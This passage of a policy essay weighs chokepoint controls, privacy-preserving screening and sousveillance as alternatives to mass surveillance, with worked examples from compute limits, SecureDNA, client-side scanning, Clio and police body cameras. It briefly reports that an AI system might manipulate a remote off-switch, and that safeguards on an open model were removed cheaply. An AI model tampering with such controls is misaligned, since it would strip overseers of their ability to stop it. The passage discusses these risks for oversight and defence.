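In *d/acc*, Buterin suggests a more drastic control. Each industrial AI chip would contain a trusted component that let it run only if it received signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Any one of these bodies could stop the chips by refusing to sign.

He wants to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years if an AI close to superintelligence began to threaten catastrophe. The signatures would be the same for every device, so the bodies couldn't keep one country's chips running while shutting down another's, and it would be hard to exempt armies. Consumer devices would not need signatures, and he thinks the nuisance of going online every week would create strong pressure to keep them exempt.

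A tyrant could also abuse this system. If he controlled one of the three bodies, he could threaten to shut down the world's AI, but he could not use the signatures to read anyone's messages. To keep his own chips running if the other two bodies objected, he would have to control them too.

Accidental shutdowns are a more ordinary problem. If each body had a one-in-1,000 chance of failing to sign in any week, because of a hack or a dispute, there would be about a 14 per cent chance of at least one accidental shutdown a year. Hospitals and power companies that had come to rely on AI could suffer badly. The designers could allow a few weeks' grace, but that would also delay an intentional shutdown.

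Sastry and colleagues discuss a similar idea, in which several parties must approve a large training run. They compare it to nuclear weapon locks that require more than one authorised person. They say it could spread power by stopping anyone from acting alone, or concentrate power in whoever holds a veto. Hackers or an AI system itself might also manipulate a remote off-switch. They regard enforcement through chips as highly speculative, and possibly justified only in extreme cases.

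Even if the system worked, it would do little against someone who already had a dangerous model on an ordinary computer. It could delay the creation of such a model but could not recall copies that already existed.

### How chokepoints wear away

Chokepoints weaken as people learn to do more with less. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, so it falls nearly threefold a year. If it falls exactly threefold, the compute needed after t years is

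compute needed today ÷ 3ᵗ

After three years, a developer needs only one twenty-seventh as much computing power, so a threshold set today would by then be 27 times too high. The researchers' range for the halving time is five to 14 months, so the factor could be anywhere from about 6 to about 150.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | How many times too high the threshold is after three years |
|---|---|
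| 1.8-fold | 6 |
| 3-fold | 27 |
| 5.3-fold | About 150 |

Chips also get cheaper. Sastry and colleagues estimated that 10²⁶ operations would cost about $100 million, and that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two to two and a half years. At the slower rate, and with efficiency tripling each year, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $100,000 five years later, which a rich cult could easily afford, though most people could not.

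A regulator could lower the threshold each year, but the controls would then reach more and more people. If the threshold had to fall threefold each year, it would drop from 10²⁶ operations to about 1.7 × 10²¹ after ten years. A gaming card running at 100 trillion operations a second could perform that many in six and a half months, so the government would have to monitor home computers to enforce the limit.

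Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will probably still need enormous amounts of compute, so regulators can keep control of them. That helps if the danger comes from the newest models, but much less with Bostrom's Type-1 technologies, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so after better ones appear.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, shorten the time further. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a broader index of capabilities, it put the average lag at about three months. The two estimates used different methods, so the gap may not have shrunk that much. An open model that matches a closed one on benchmarks may also be less useful in practice.

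Once a developer has released a model's weights, anybody with enough hardware can run it, and removing its safeguards can be cheap. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics processor and $200. Controls on compute therefore work best as a way to gain time to prepare defences, a period Toner calls the adaptation buffer.

Nuclear material has weakened much more slowly as a chokepoint. Enrichment has become cheaper since 1945, but every nuclear bomb still needs fissile material, however clever its design. DNA screening falls in between, because better benchtop machines could let laboratories make their own DNA instead of ordering it from the companies that now screen orders.

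### What if the ingredients are already everywhere?

Bostrom objects to relying on such controls because a weapon's ingredients may already be common when someone discovers how to misuse them. The record of controls on plutonium and DNA doesn't refute this, since a future weapon might need neither.

A weapon made from common ingredients may still require an unusual instrument or a purchased service, and either can be a chokepoint, which weakens the objection. The chemicals in DNA, for example, are in every living thing, but machines that assemble them in a chosen order are less common. Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario assumes that no such step is needed.

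Policy also partly determines how common an input becomes. Suppose the number of benchtop DNA machines doubles every two years. If a government waits six years to require locks on new ones, eight times as many unlocked machines will be in use as if it had acted immediately. The same reasoning supports Bostrom's own preference for a few closely monitored DNA suppliers. His objection is therefore a good reason to create chokepoints early, but it supports watching everybody only if a weapon appears that has no chokepoint.

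### Are customer checks surveillance by another name?

Controls on materials are themselves a form of surveillance to some extent. A DNA company that verifies its customers records who they are and what they ordered. Under the new American policy, approved screening programs will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. A biologist might reasonably worry that a rival could steal her unpublished work, or that an unusual but harmless order could put her under suspicion.

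The checks are still very different from a freedom tag. Like Mill's register of poisons, they apply only to people who buy a particular product, and they reveal nothing about those people's friends or politics. Most people will never order DNA or rent thousands of AI chips. Cryptography can also let a company screen an order without reading it.

The greater danger is that the checks will spread. In the early 1970s the US government made banks report cash transactions above $10,000, and it kept that threshold for more than fifty years. Adjusted for inflation, the threshold would have been above $70,000 by 2023. Because it stayed fixed, the rule came to cover many more ordinary customers. A fixed compute threshold would likewise cover more ordinary companies if they kept using more compute.

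Sastry and colleagues propose several limits to prevent this. Regulators would exclude consumer hardware, check only direct purchasers of large amounts of compute, and review their thresholds at least once a year. Laws would restrict what information regulators could demand, and courts could review their decisions. New hardware might eventually let a data centre prove whether it had followed the rules with a single yes or no.

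These limits are easiest to maintain while the dangerous input is expensive and rare. If ordinary households could afford it, a government would have to give up the control or extend it to nearly everyone.

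## Monitoring only the dangerous activity

Someone screening a DNA order for dangerous sequences only needs to know whether it contains any. But a screener who reads the order learns much more, including what the scientist is working on. A bomb-sniffing dog avoids this problem because it can alert its handler to explosives in a suitcase without revealing what else the owner packed.

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the dog as an example of structured transparency. A system has this property to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with it.

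Ordinary records make it difficult to monitor only the dangerous activity. Anyone who receives a copy of a document can use it for something else. Records also mix useful facts with irrelevant ones. Someone who shows her driving licence to prove her age, for example, also reveals her address. An inspector could prevent misuse, but he would have to see the information himself, so somebody would have to monitor him too.

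### The five parts

Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five parts. Suppose a laboratory orders DNA, and the company that makes it asks an outside service whether the sequence is dangerous.

- **Input privacy** means that the service can check the order without seeing the sequence.
- **Output privacy** means that nobody can work backwards from the answers to something they weren't supposed to learn. For example, a company shouldn't be able to reconstruct the list of dangerous sequences by sending millions of test orders.
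- **Input verification** means that the service can confirm where information came from, such as whether a real biosafety officer approved the laboratory's work with a dangerous virus.
- **Output verification** means that an auditor can confirm that the company checked the order against the current list, without reading the order.
- **Flow governance** settles who can change the system, for example by adding a sequence to the list, and stops anyone else from doing so.

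Privacy and verification usually conflict, because the easiest way to verify something is to look at it. Cryptography can sometimes provide both.

### How SecureDNA checks an order

SecureDNA is a free screening system that a Swiss foundation launched in late 2022. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) explain how it works in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*.

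SecureDNA compares sequences by their hashes, which are scrambled versions that nobody can directly unscramble. Without a secret key in the hashing, anyone could hash known viruses and see which ones matched. The key prevents this as long as neither the company nor the database of dangerous sequences holds it, so SecureDNA gives it to separate computers called keyservers.

1. The company's software cuts the order into short, overlapping pieces.
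2. It disguises each piece with a random number that only it knows, and sends the result to the keyservers.
3. The keyservers apply the secret key to the disguised piece and send it back.
4. The company removes the disguise, which leaves a fingerprint that depends on the piece and the key.
5. It sends the fingerprints to the database, which holds fingerprints of dangerous sequences made with the same key.
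6. The database reports any matches and signs a dated record of the check.

A small example shows how someone can apply a key to a number without seeing the number. Let the piece be 2, the disguise 3 and the key 5. The company sends 2³, which is 8. The keyserver returns 8⁵, which is 32,768. The company takes the cube root and gets 32, which is 2⁵, the same fingerprint it would have got by applying the key directly. Numbers this small would be easy to guess, so real systems use enormous ones and a kind of arithmetic that is very hard to reverse.

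The screening reveals nothing about the sequence to the keyservers. It reveals to the database how long the order is and which database entries match, but not what sequences those entries stand for. The company still sees the whole order, because it has to make the DNA. A laboratory that wanted to keep its work from the company too could use a benchtop machine with the screening software built in.

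Each keyserver holds only a share of the key. In one arrangement, any three of five keyservers can do the calculation together, but two can't recover the key. The keyservers also replace their shares regularly, so a thief would have to break into three of them between replacements.

Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million base pairs of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers. It would have refused 0.41 per cent of the genes, all of them closely related to a listed hazard. Many of the customers who ordered those genes probably had good reasons. The system will let an order through if an approved laboratory attaches a digital certificate from its biosafety officer. The prototype's servers cost about $8,000 a year and could screen ten billion base pairs in that time.

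This is good evidence that the system rarely troubles harmless customers, but much weaker evidence that it would stop a determined attacker. Baum and colleagues themselves expect screening to become gradually less effective as people design new sequences that resemble nothing on the list.

Even with good cryptography, the public must trust companies not to skip the check, and must trust the people who compile the list. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, point out that the system ultimately depends on the SecureDNA Foundation, which generates the key, issues the certificates and releases the software. They also found a weakness in how the system's computers identified one another, which a later version fixed.

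### Computing with data nobody can see

SecureDNA's divided key is an example of secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate something from their private data and each learns only the agreed result. Suppose three DNA companies want to know the total number of borderline orders one customer has placed with them, without telling one another their own figures. Each splits its figure into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one part, and sends one to each of the others.

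| | Part for A | Part for B | Part for C | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 7 | −9 | 4 | 2 |
| Company B | −3 | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| Company C | 6 | −1 | −4 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | −5 | −2 | 3 |

Each company adds up the parts in its own column and announces the total. The three totals add up to 3, the right answer, but no single part reveals anything about a company's figure. Two companies could still work out the third's figure by pooling what they know, so the method protects privacy better when more companies take part.

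Homomorphic encryption lets one computer do the whole calculation on data it can't read. The method is like an opaque, locked box with gloves built into the side. A worker can assemble the parts inside by touch, but only the owner can open the box and take out the finished object. Homomorphic encryption takes a great deal of computing even for simple tasks. Multiparty computation needs less, but the parties have to exchange many more messages.

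Trask and colleagues warn that such tools are "morally agnostic". A government could use them to find everyone who owned a banned book while learning nothing else about those people.

### Scanning private messages

The best-known large-scale test of narrow monitoring is in child protection. Many messaging services use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and the recipient can read a message. Client-side scanning gets around this by checking the content on the user's own device, before encryption or after decryption.

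In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud storage. The phone would make a perceptual hash of each photo, a fingerprint that stays much the same if someone resizes the picture. It would then compare the hash with a list based on material from child protection organisations. Apple would be able to examine the matches only after an account had about 30 of them.

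The threshold was a good defence against accidental matches. Suppose a billion people have 10,000 photos each, and each innocent photo has a one-in-a-million chance of matching. If one match were enough to flag someone, the system would wrongly flag about ten million people. Requiring three matches would reduce that to about 165, and requiring 30 would almost certainly reduce it to zero. These figures hold only if the mistakes are unrelated, which might not be true of 30 similar pictures from the same beach holiday. A threshold would also miss a person who needs to order a dangerous virus only once.

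Deliberate false matches are harder to protect people against. Researchers soon found ways to make harmless pictures match, so someone could send them to an enemy. Apple postponed the plan and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023 Erik Neuenschwander, an Apple executive, wrote that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

Fourteen security researchers had made a similar case in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), arguing that client-side scanning is bulk interception spread across everybody's devices. Once the software is on every phone, only a policy decision keeps it from searching for other pictures, and a software update would be enough to make it search text. Governments could order both changes, and the researchers say that Britain, Australia and the European Union already had laws for this.

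Outsiders would struggle to notice such a change. Possessing the images is illegal in many countries, so independent experts can't simply inspect the originals behind the list. A government could secretly add a photograph of a protest, and the phone's owner would see only another meaningless fingerprint. Abelson and colleagues cite a precedent, China's Green Dam software, which the government ordered for new computers in 2009. It was supposed to block pornography, but it also looked for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities.

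The cryptographer Ronald Rivest co-wrote both this paper and the one on SecureDNA. The two positions are consistent, because a DNA company has only DNA orders to search. A corrupt government could misuse the company's screening to find out who was studying a certain virus, but not who was organising a strike. A phone contains evidence of both, and of nearly everything else its owner does.

### The European proposal

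The European Union has been arguing about message scanning since May 2022. Mondaq's *Chat Control* explains that the European Commission wanted authorities to be able to order services, including encrypted ones, to scan for child abuse images and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. The European Parliament rejected this for encrypted services in 2023. In October 2025 the Danish presidency of the Council, which represents the member governments, proposed dropping compulsory scanning altogether.

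Temporary EU rules allowing voluntary scanning expired in April 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection*, ministers restored them in July, until 3 April 2028, but excluded end-to-end encrypted communications. Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* notes that the wording also protects messages a device has not yet encrypted, which rules out client-side scanning. It adds that the requirement for a person to confirm a match before the company reports it applies mainly when the image is new or the software flags possible grooming, so some reports overstated the rule by saying that a person must check every match.

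*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) reported on 1 December that negotiators had provisionally left encrypted content out of the permanent law as well. They still disagreed about all other scanning. At least nine governments wanted companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament's negotiators wanted searches for known images only, aimed at particular users and approved by a judge, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026). In June, *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) had described the choice as one between voluntary scanning of all users and compulsory scanning of suspects. The next round of talks was due on 8 December.

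A search can be narrow in what it looks for or in whom it looks at. Scanning everyone's pictures for known images of child sexual abuse is narrow only in what it looks for. The Internet Watch Foundation, which compiles one of the lists of these images, considers this matching effective and respectful of privacy, and it does reveal little about people whose pictures don't match. Grooming can't be detected by matching messages against a list of known ones, so a program has to judge what an adult's messages mean. Abelson and colleagues say that Europol, the EU's police agency, was using a list of about 5,000 words to look for talk of drugs and guns. If such a list were used on everyone's phone, it would probably flag many innocent people, such as hunters and novelists.

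The European case partly supports the fear of expansion, since most of the remaining dispute is about going beyond known images. But it also shows that a legislature can narrow a scheme. After four years of argument, the plan covers less than the Commission first proposed.

### Reviewing conversations with AI

AI companies have a similar problem. A few of their users may want help with weapons, while most ask about health, work or relationships and would rather nobody read what they wrote. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models without staff reading the conversations.

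Claude first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few users or conversations. Claude writes a description of each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that contain private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final descriptions. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later paper by outside researchers, studies how someone might extract private information from such summaries.

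These protections make Clio nearly useless against a lone plotter, because he would be in a group of one, which the software would discard. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio can't find an isolated case of extreme misuse, because it detects only patterns across many conversations.

When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check. A small number of authorised staff can then trace the results to individual accounts. The company has used this to catch networks of accounts that were producing spam or sexual role-play. It doesn't ban anyone automatically on the basis of Clio's groups alone, which is sensible. Anthropic also used Clio to find that its other filters had wrongly flagged requests for help with a CV and conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

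Later systems look for specific dangers during a conversation. In early 2025 Anthropic reported on constitutional classifiers, filters trained to recognise requests for help with weapons such as nerve agents. In automated tests, they cut the success rate of attempts to get around the model's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They also refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests. That would be 3,800 mistakes in a million ordinary requests, which is tolerable if each mistake only leaves someone without an answer, but would be much worse if each led to a visit from the police. In August 2025 OpenAI said that its reviewers might tell the police about a user who posed an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others.

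The objections to message scanning apply here too. Users can't inspect the filters, and a government could order a company to look for something new. Clio also covered much more than catastrophic weapons from the beginning. Before the 2024 American elections, Anthropic used it to look for election-related misuse, and most of the election activity Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material. A private company may refuse to help with such material, but a government that controlled the same system could find out who was writing it.

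### Requiring several parties to agree

Cryptography can enforce Bostrom's safeguard against turnkey totalitarianism, the consent of several independent parties, by dividing a key as SecureDNA does.

The number of key holders who must agree matters a great deal. Suppose each has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt in a given year, and a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable or refusing to agree in a real emergency.

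| Who must agree | Chance that corrupt holders can misuse the system | Chance that it fails in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 10% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 41% |

The three-out-of-five rule is better than a single holder in both respects. But the figures hold only if the holders fail independently. If there were also a 1 per cent chance each year that one government gained control of all five, the risk of misuse under the rule would rise from 0.12 to about 1.1 per cent. Five agencies in the same country, under laws that the same parliament can change, therefore give much less protection than they seem to.

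Apple said that its list would include only images that at least two child protection organisations, under different governments, had submitted independently, which would have made it harder for one government to add a picture of a protest. But Apple would still have written the software, so a government could have tried to make Apple change how the phone used the list. SecureDNA has the same weakness, because the foundation that divides the key also releases the software, and dividing a key does little good if one party can replace the software.

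To prevent this, the independent parties would also have to approve every change to the software and the list, and someone outside the system would need a way to check that each device ran the approved version. That is feasible for a few keyservers or a data centre, but much harder for billions of phones, which need frequent security updates.

### When a narrow search is enough

A narrow search can replace general surveillance when the dangerous act has a recognisable signature and must happen somewhere the authorities already know about. For example, the DNA of a listed virus has a recognisable sequence, and an order for it goes through a DNA supplier or a synthesis machine.

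In the "easy nukes" scenario, the bomb has a clear signature, but someone could assemble it in any kitchen. A camera that reported only the bomb would reveal far less than a freedom tag, but every kitchen would need a camera, and a later government could change what the cameras reported. With some laboratory work, by contrast, the police know the place, but the dangerous act has no clear signature.

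Monitors can't know what signs to look for when nobody has thought of the weapon yet, and they may not know where to look either. Software could instead flag anything unusual, but research is often unusual, so it would flag many honest scientists. The authorities could also record everything and search it once they knew what to look for, but that would still be general surveillance.

Baum and colleagues propose a limited version of this monitoring for DNA orders. Companies would keep encrypted fingerprints of past orders, and several trusted parties would hold the keys and release them only after a catastrophe. Investigators could then look for whoever had ordered a newly discovered pathogen. This might prevent a second attack and deter some people from attempting a first, though not the apocalyptic residual.

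Whether screening works therefore depends largely on who discovers a dangerous sequence first. If a responsible scientist does, she can add it to SecureDNA's list without revealing it to the keyservers or the database, and companies that screen against the updated list can refuse to make it. If an attacker does, the list won't contain the sequence when he places his order.

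## Transparency in both directions: citizens who record the authorities

Even a narrow search requires the public to trust the people who run it, unless citizens can watch them in return. In the High-tech Panopticon the state watches its citizens, while in sousveillance citizens record the people who govern or police them. Mann, Nolan and Wellman built the word from the French for "below" and "to watch" in *Sousveillance* (2003). In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the science-fiction writer David Brin defended a more radical proposal, to let everyone watch everyone, including officials.

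### Brin's two cities

In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the book's first chapter, Brin describes two cities with cameras on every lamp post and almost no street crime. In one, only the police see the pictures. In the other, anyone can use a wristwatch to view any camera, whether to look for a lost child or check that nobody is lurking round a corner. Citizens can also watch the police station, including the room where officers monitor the cameras, but homes stay private.

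Brin thinks cameras will spread whatever the law says, because they keep getting smaller and cheaper. In his view, privacy laws would not stop the rich, the police or skilled technicians from using them, so the choice is whether everyone else has access too. He values privacy but would choose accountability over it if he had to, because free people can demand some privacy, and he doubts freedom can survive without accountability.

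Brin also thinks openness can protect privacy. People in a restaurant seldom stare at other tables because someone would notice. If the owner put up paper screens, a snoop could make a small hole and watch unseen. But a person who looks through a distant camera is also unseen, so the analogy holds only if the system shows people who has been watching them. Brin mentions software that might do this.

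He was right that cameras would spread, but the law still affects what people do with the pictures. Clearview AI collected billions of faces from the internet, but in 2022 it settled a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law by agreeing not to sell most private American companies access to its database. He was also too optimistic about how much cameras reduce crime. He reports that crime fell to one-seventieth of its former level near the cameras in the English town of King's Lynn, whereas the review of 76 evaluations found an average fall of about 13 per cent.

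### Equal access and unequal power

The security researcher Bruce Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, objects that the same information is worth more to the powerful. A police officer who sees someone's identity card can search databases, create a record or put the person on a watch list. Seeing the officer's card in return gives the citizen no comparable power. Schneier suggests thinking of power as an exponent:

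value of information = information ^ power

Suppose information is worth its quantity raised to an exponent that represents the holder's power, which is 1 for a citizen and 2 for the police. If each has ten units of information about the other, the citizen's is worth 10 and the police's 100. If both disclose twice as much, the values become 20 and 400, so equal disclosure doubles the police's relative advantage from 10 times to 20 times. The numbers are only an illustration, since nobody can measure power this way.

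Brin's *In Defense of a Transparent Society* replies that secrecy helps the powerful even more. Brin argues that citizens can increase their own power by joining campaign groups, and can set powerful institutions against one another. He also claims, too strongly, that judges dismiss the charges every time the police arrest someone for recording them. In 2014, Denver police surrounded a man who had filmed them punching a suspect, and an officer searched his tablet for the video. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that he could not sue them for violating his right to record, because the law had not clearly established that right at the time.

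Boing Boing (2008) raises another problem, that the public can't be sure the powerful are disclosing everything. For example, a citizen who can watch one camera control room doesn't know whether there is another control room.

Buterin's April 2025 essay on privacy also discusses Brin's book, according to Digital Money Box's *Vitalik Buterin Calls for Stronger Privacy in Web3, Citing Rising Data Risks*. ForkLog reports that he thinks the ideal of full transparency assumed rational, well-meaning leaders, and that he sees tolerance declining, along with trust in leaders.

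*Vitalik Buterin on privacy*, on moera-blog, attributes to Buterin an undated post that goes further. Its writer once thought that in a well-run society everyone should probably see everything. He came to think that people would need some privacy even in a perfectly equal and fair society, because without it they would spend their lives managing what others thought of them. He came to distrust the public as well as governments after internet mobs got people fired for their political views.

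Equal access doesn't protect a minority from its neighbours, which is a serious problem for Brin. If a town is hostile to Muslims, a camera outside the mosque lets everyone see who goes in, and the worshippers gain little from being able to watch the supermarket. Bostrom similarly worries that surveillance could let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life. Practical Ethics' *Panopticon Problems* suggests that purists may be the main trouble with a society where everyone watches everyone.

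### What recordings of officials have achieved

In 2001 Mann and his students walked around a Canadian city with wearable cameras and projectors. Mann and colleagues found that ordinary people often let other ordinary people film them, but shop staff and guards generally objected. Objections were strongest in places that had many cameras, such as casinos and jewellers. Staff were more tolerant if the wearer said an employer required the camera. The performances were not controlled experiments, but they suggest that institutions with surveillance cameras dislike being filmed by the public.

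Researchers have studied police body cameras much more rigorously. In Rialto, California, a trial that began in 2012 randomly assigned shifts to use cameras or not. Officers used force about half as often on shifts with cameras, and complaints across the department fell by about 90 per cent from the year before. But the department was small, with only 54 front-line officers.

The Washington, D.C. trial was much larger. David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock, who published the results in 2019, randomly assigned 2,224 officers to work with or without cameras. They compared the two groups' use of force, complaints against them, arrests and court outcomes, and found only small differences, none of them statistically significant. Officers without cameras often worked beside officers who had them, which may have hidden some of the effect. Washington's police had also been through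 years of reform, so there may have been less misconduct to prevent.

Later reviews disagree somewhat about the effects of police body cameras. Cynthia Lum and colleagues reviewed 30 studies in 2020 and found no consistent effect on the use of force. Complaints fell, but this may be because people became less willing to complain. In 2021 a team that included the University of Chicago Crime Lab estimated that cameras reduced complaints by about 17 per cent and the use of force by nearly 10 per cent.

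Control over the recording may explain some of the variation. In 2016 Barak Ariel and colleagues reported that police use of force fell by 37 per cent where officers kept their cameras on as instructed, and rose by 71 per cent where they chose when to record. The researchers did not randomly assign how closely officers followed the instructions, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

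Body cameras are also a weak test of sousveillance, because they point at the citizen and the police keep the footage. When a Minneapolis officer killed George Floyd in May 2020, the police first described the death as a "medical incident". Officers' cameras had recorded the killing, but the public learned what had happened from a video by Darnella Frazier, a 17-year-old bystander.

Video has contradicted American officials in more recent cases too. In November 2025 a federal judge in Chicago, Sara Ellis, wrote that the Border Patrol commander Gregory Bovino had admitted he lied when he said a rock hit him before he threw tear gas at a crowd. In January 2026 federal agents in Minneapolis shot dead Alex Pretti, a nurse who had been filming them. The Department of Homeland Security said he had approached officers with a handgun. Bystanders' videos showed him holding a phone, and appeared to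 show an agent taking a gun from Pretti's waist before the shooting began.

Authorities have also tried to discourage recording. In July 2025 Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, said that violence against agents included videotaping them during operations. That October Apple removed Eyes Up, an app that collected videos of immigration arrests, during a government campaign against apps that tracked agents. But in August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking an Indiana law that let the police tell people to stay 25 feet away from them, because the law was too vague.

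We can't infer from these cases how often recording prevents abuse, since people hear mainly about the most shocking videos. The cases do show that a bystander can discredit a false official account within hours. Punishing the officials is harder. In the Rodney King case of 1991, which Mann and colleagues call probably the best-known recent example of sousveillance, a state jury convicted none of the officers filmed beating him, though a federal jury later convicted two of them.

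### Could neighbours and colleagues detect a plot?

Recording officials helps curb abuse of power, but Bostrom's argument for surveillance is mainly about private attackers. Brin claims in *DAVID BRIN's transparency page* that informed citizens can also help against attackers, and were the most effective defenders on 11 September 2001. Passengers on the fourth hijacked plane learned of the earlier attacks by phone and fought the hijackers, who crashed it in a field short of their target. But the passengers acted after the attack had begun, and waiting until a contagious pathogen has been released could be too late to stop it.

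Friends and relatives sometimes know earlier. In a 2014 study of 119 lone-actor terrorists by Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert, 64 per cent had told family or friends that they intended to do something connected with terrorism. If half of such plotters had a confidant who warned the police, the police would hear about 32 per cent of plots. That would be valuable against ordinary terrorism but far too little against a weapon so dangerous that the police had to stop 99.99 per cent of plots.

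Larger groups are more vulnerable to informers. If each member of a five-person team had a 20 per cent chance of going to the police, at least one would do so in about 67 per cent of plots. A cult's hold over its members could make informing much less likely.

Openness helped to catch Ted Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber. The Washington Post printed his manifesto in 1995, and his brother recognised the ideas and alerted the FBI. By then Kaczynski had sent or planted 16 bombs over 17 years and killed three people. A similar delay would be disastrous if the attacker had a more powerful weapon.

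A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. A counsellor who treated Bruce Ivins in 2000 later told reporters that he had described a plan to poison a young woman. She said she told the police, who said they could do nothing without the woman's full name or address. Two weeks before Andreas Lubitz crashed his airliner, a doctor recommended that he enter a psychiatric hospital, but nobody told the airline. Clearer rules about when doctors may break confidentiality could help in such cases without exposing everyone's medical records.

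Neighbours are less likely than doctors or relatives to know much about a person. Mann and colleagues point out that few people live in places where watching the neighbours is a practical form of social control. City houses are often empty during the day, and most friends and relatives live elsewhere.

Brin's cameras would let strangers watch as well, but people have limited time for watching. If everyone spent ten minutes a day watching one other person, each person would on average be watched for about 1 per cent of their waking hours. Much of that time would probably go to celebrities and former partners. Because Brin keeps homes private, nobody would see someone building a bomb in a kitchen. A plotter could also watch the control room to find out whether the police were following him.

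Reports from the public would include many mistakes. If one person in 1,000 wrongly reported someone each year, a country of 300 million would receive 300,000 false reports, or about 820 a day. The police could check that many, but rewards for reporting could greatly increase the number and create something like the Stasi's network of informers.

### Could openness spread the dangerous knowledge?

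Making everyone's activities public could also help people build weapons. Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for a risk that comes from spreading true information. A camera above a virologist's bench might help a colleague notice something suspicious, but if anyone could watch, attackers could also learn from the footage. It could help beginners a great deal, since those in the trial by Hong and colleagues rated YouTube above any single AI model.

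The more people see a dangerous discovery, the more likely it is that someone will publish it. Bostrom calls a version of this problem the unilateralist's curse. Even people who share the same goals judge risks differently, so in a large enough group someone will probably act on a bad judgment. If 1,000 people saw the discovery and each had a 0.5 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one would publish it would be about 99 per cent.

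Secrecy is also dangerous because a government can use it to avoid scrutiny. Bostrom mentions the journalist Howard Morland, who wrote about the design of the hydrogen bomb for The Progressive, an American magazine, in 1979. Morland argued that secrecy let the nuclear establishment operate without public challenge. The government sued to stop publication but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist has used the article to build a bomb, partly because a bomb also requires fissile material. For a pathogen that is easy to make, getting the instructions might be the last obstacle.

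Openness can also help defenders, because more people can work on a countermeasure. But a complete public recording of the work would give attackers the method at the same time as defenders.

### Recording only the watchers

A more limited arrangement would record and audit everything the watchers do while letting citizens keep their privacy. Schneier favours this kind of openness and wants cameras on police and in offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists. He argues that openness in government narrows the gap in power, while forced openness among ordinary people widens it. He gives the example of Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old murder suspect who secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective denied under oath questioning Crespo. After the recording came out, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years in prison instead of 15 and charged the detective with perjury.

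Brin objects that powerful people would control the definition of "powerful." A rule based on duties would give them less control. Under such a rule, an officer could have privacy at home but not from auditors while searching a database of citizens' records.

The recordings could also expose citizens, because a video of an officer's screen shows the person he is looking at. The public could instead see totals and audit results, while independent auditors checked a tamper-proof log of who had searched for whom, when and why. The supervisors of Bostrom's freedom officers would do some of this, but they would work for the system they were supposed to check.

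Audits are better at finding repeated abuse than a single misuse. If auditors check a random share f of searches and recognise every abuse they see, an officer who makes k abusive searches gets caught with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k

If auditors check 2 per cent of searches, an officer who makes one search for a former girlfriend has a 2 per cent chance of getting caught. If he makes 50, the chance is about 64 per cent. One search could be enough to betray a dissident, so auditors would need to check every search about politicians, journalists and other likely targets.

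American experience suggests that audits can help. Justice Department reviews found that FBI staff had broken the rules for searching databases that included Section 702 messages, and a court opinion published in 2023 revealed more than 278,000 improper searches over several years. The targets included people arrested at protests after George Floyd's death and donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI tightened its rules, and its searches for information about Americans fell from about three million in the year ending November 2021 to about 57,000 two years later. More than half of the earlier searches came from one investigation of cyberattacks, so the tighter rules explain only part of the fall.

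Recording the watchers would do little to stop private attackers, except perhaps one who worked for the surveillance system. It would mainly make the system itself safer. In the earlier break-even example, surveillance did more harm than good if lasting totalitarianism would be more than twice as bad as the catastrophe. If recording the watchers halved the risk of totalitarianism that surveillance added, totalitarianism would have to be more than four times as bad as the catastrophe for surveillance to do more harm than good.

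Auditors can reduce the risk this much only if the government can't easily get rid of them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had reviewed the telephone records programme. That left the Board with one member, too few to open a new investigation.
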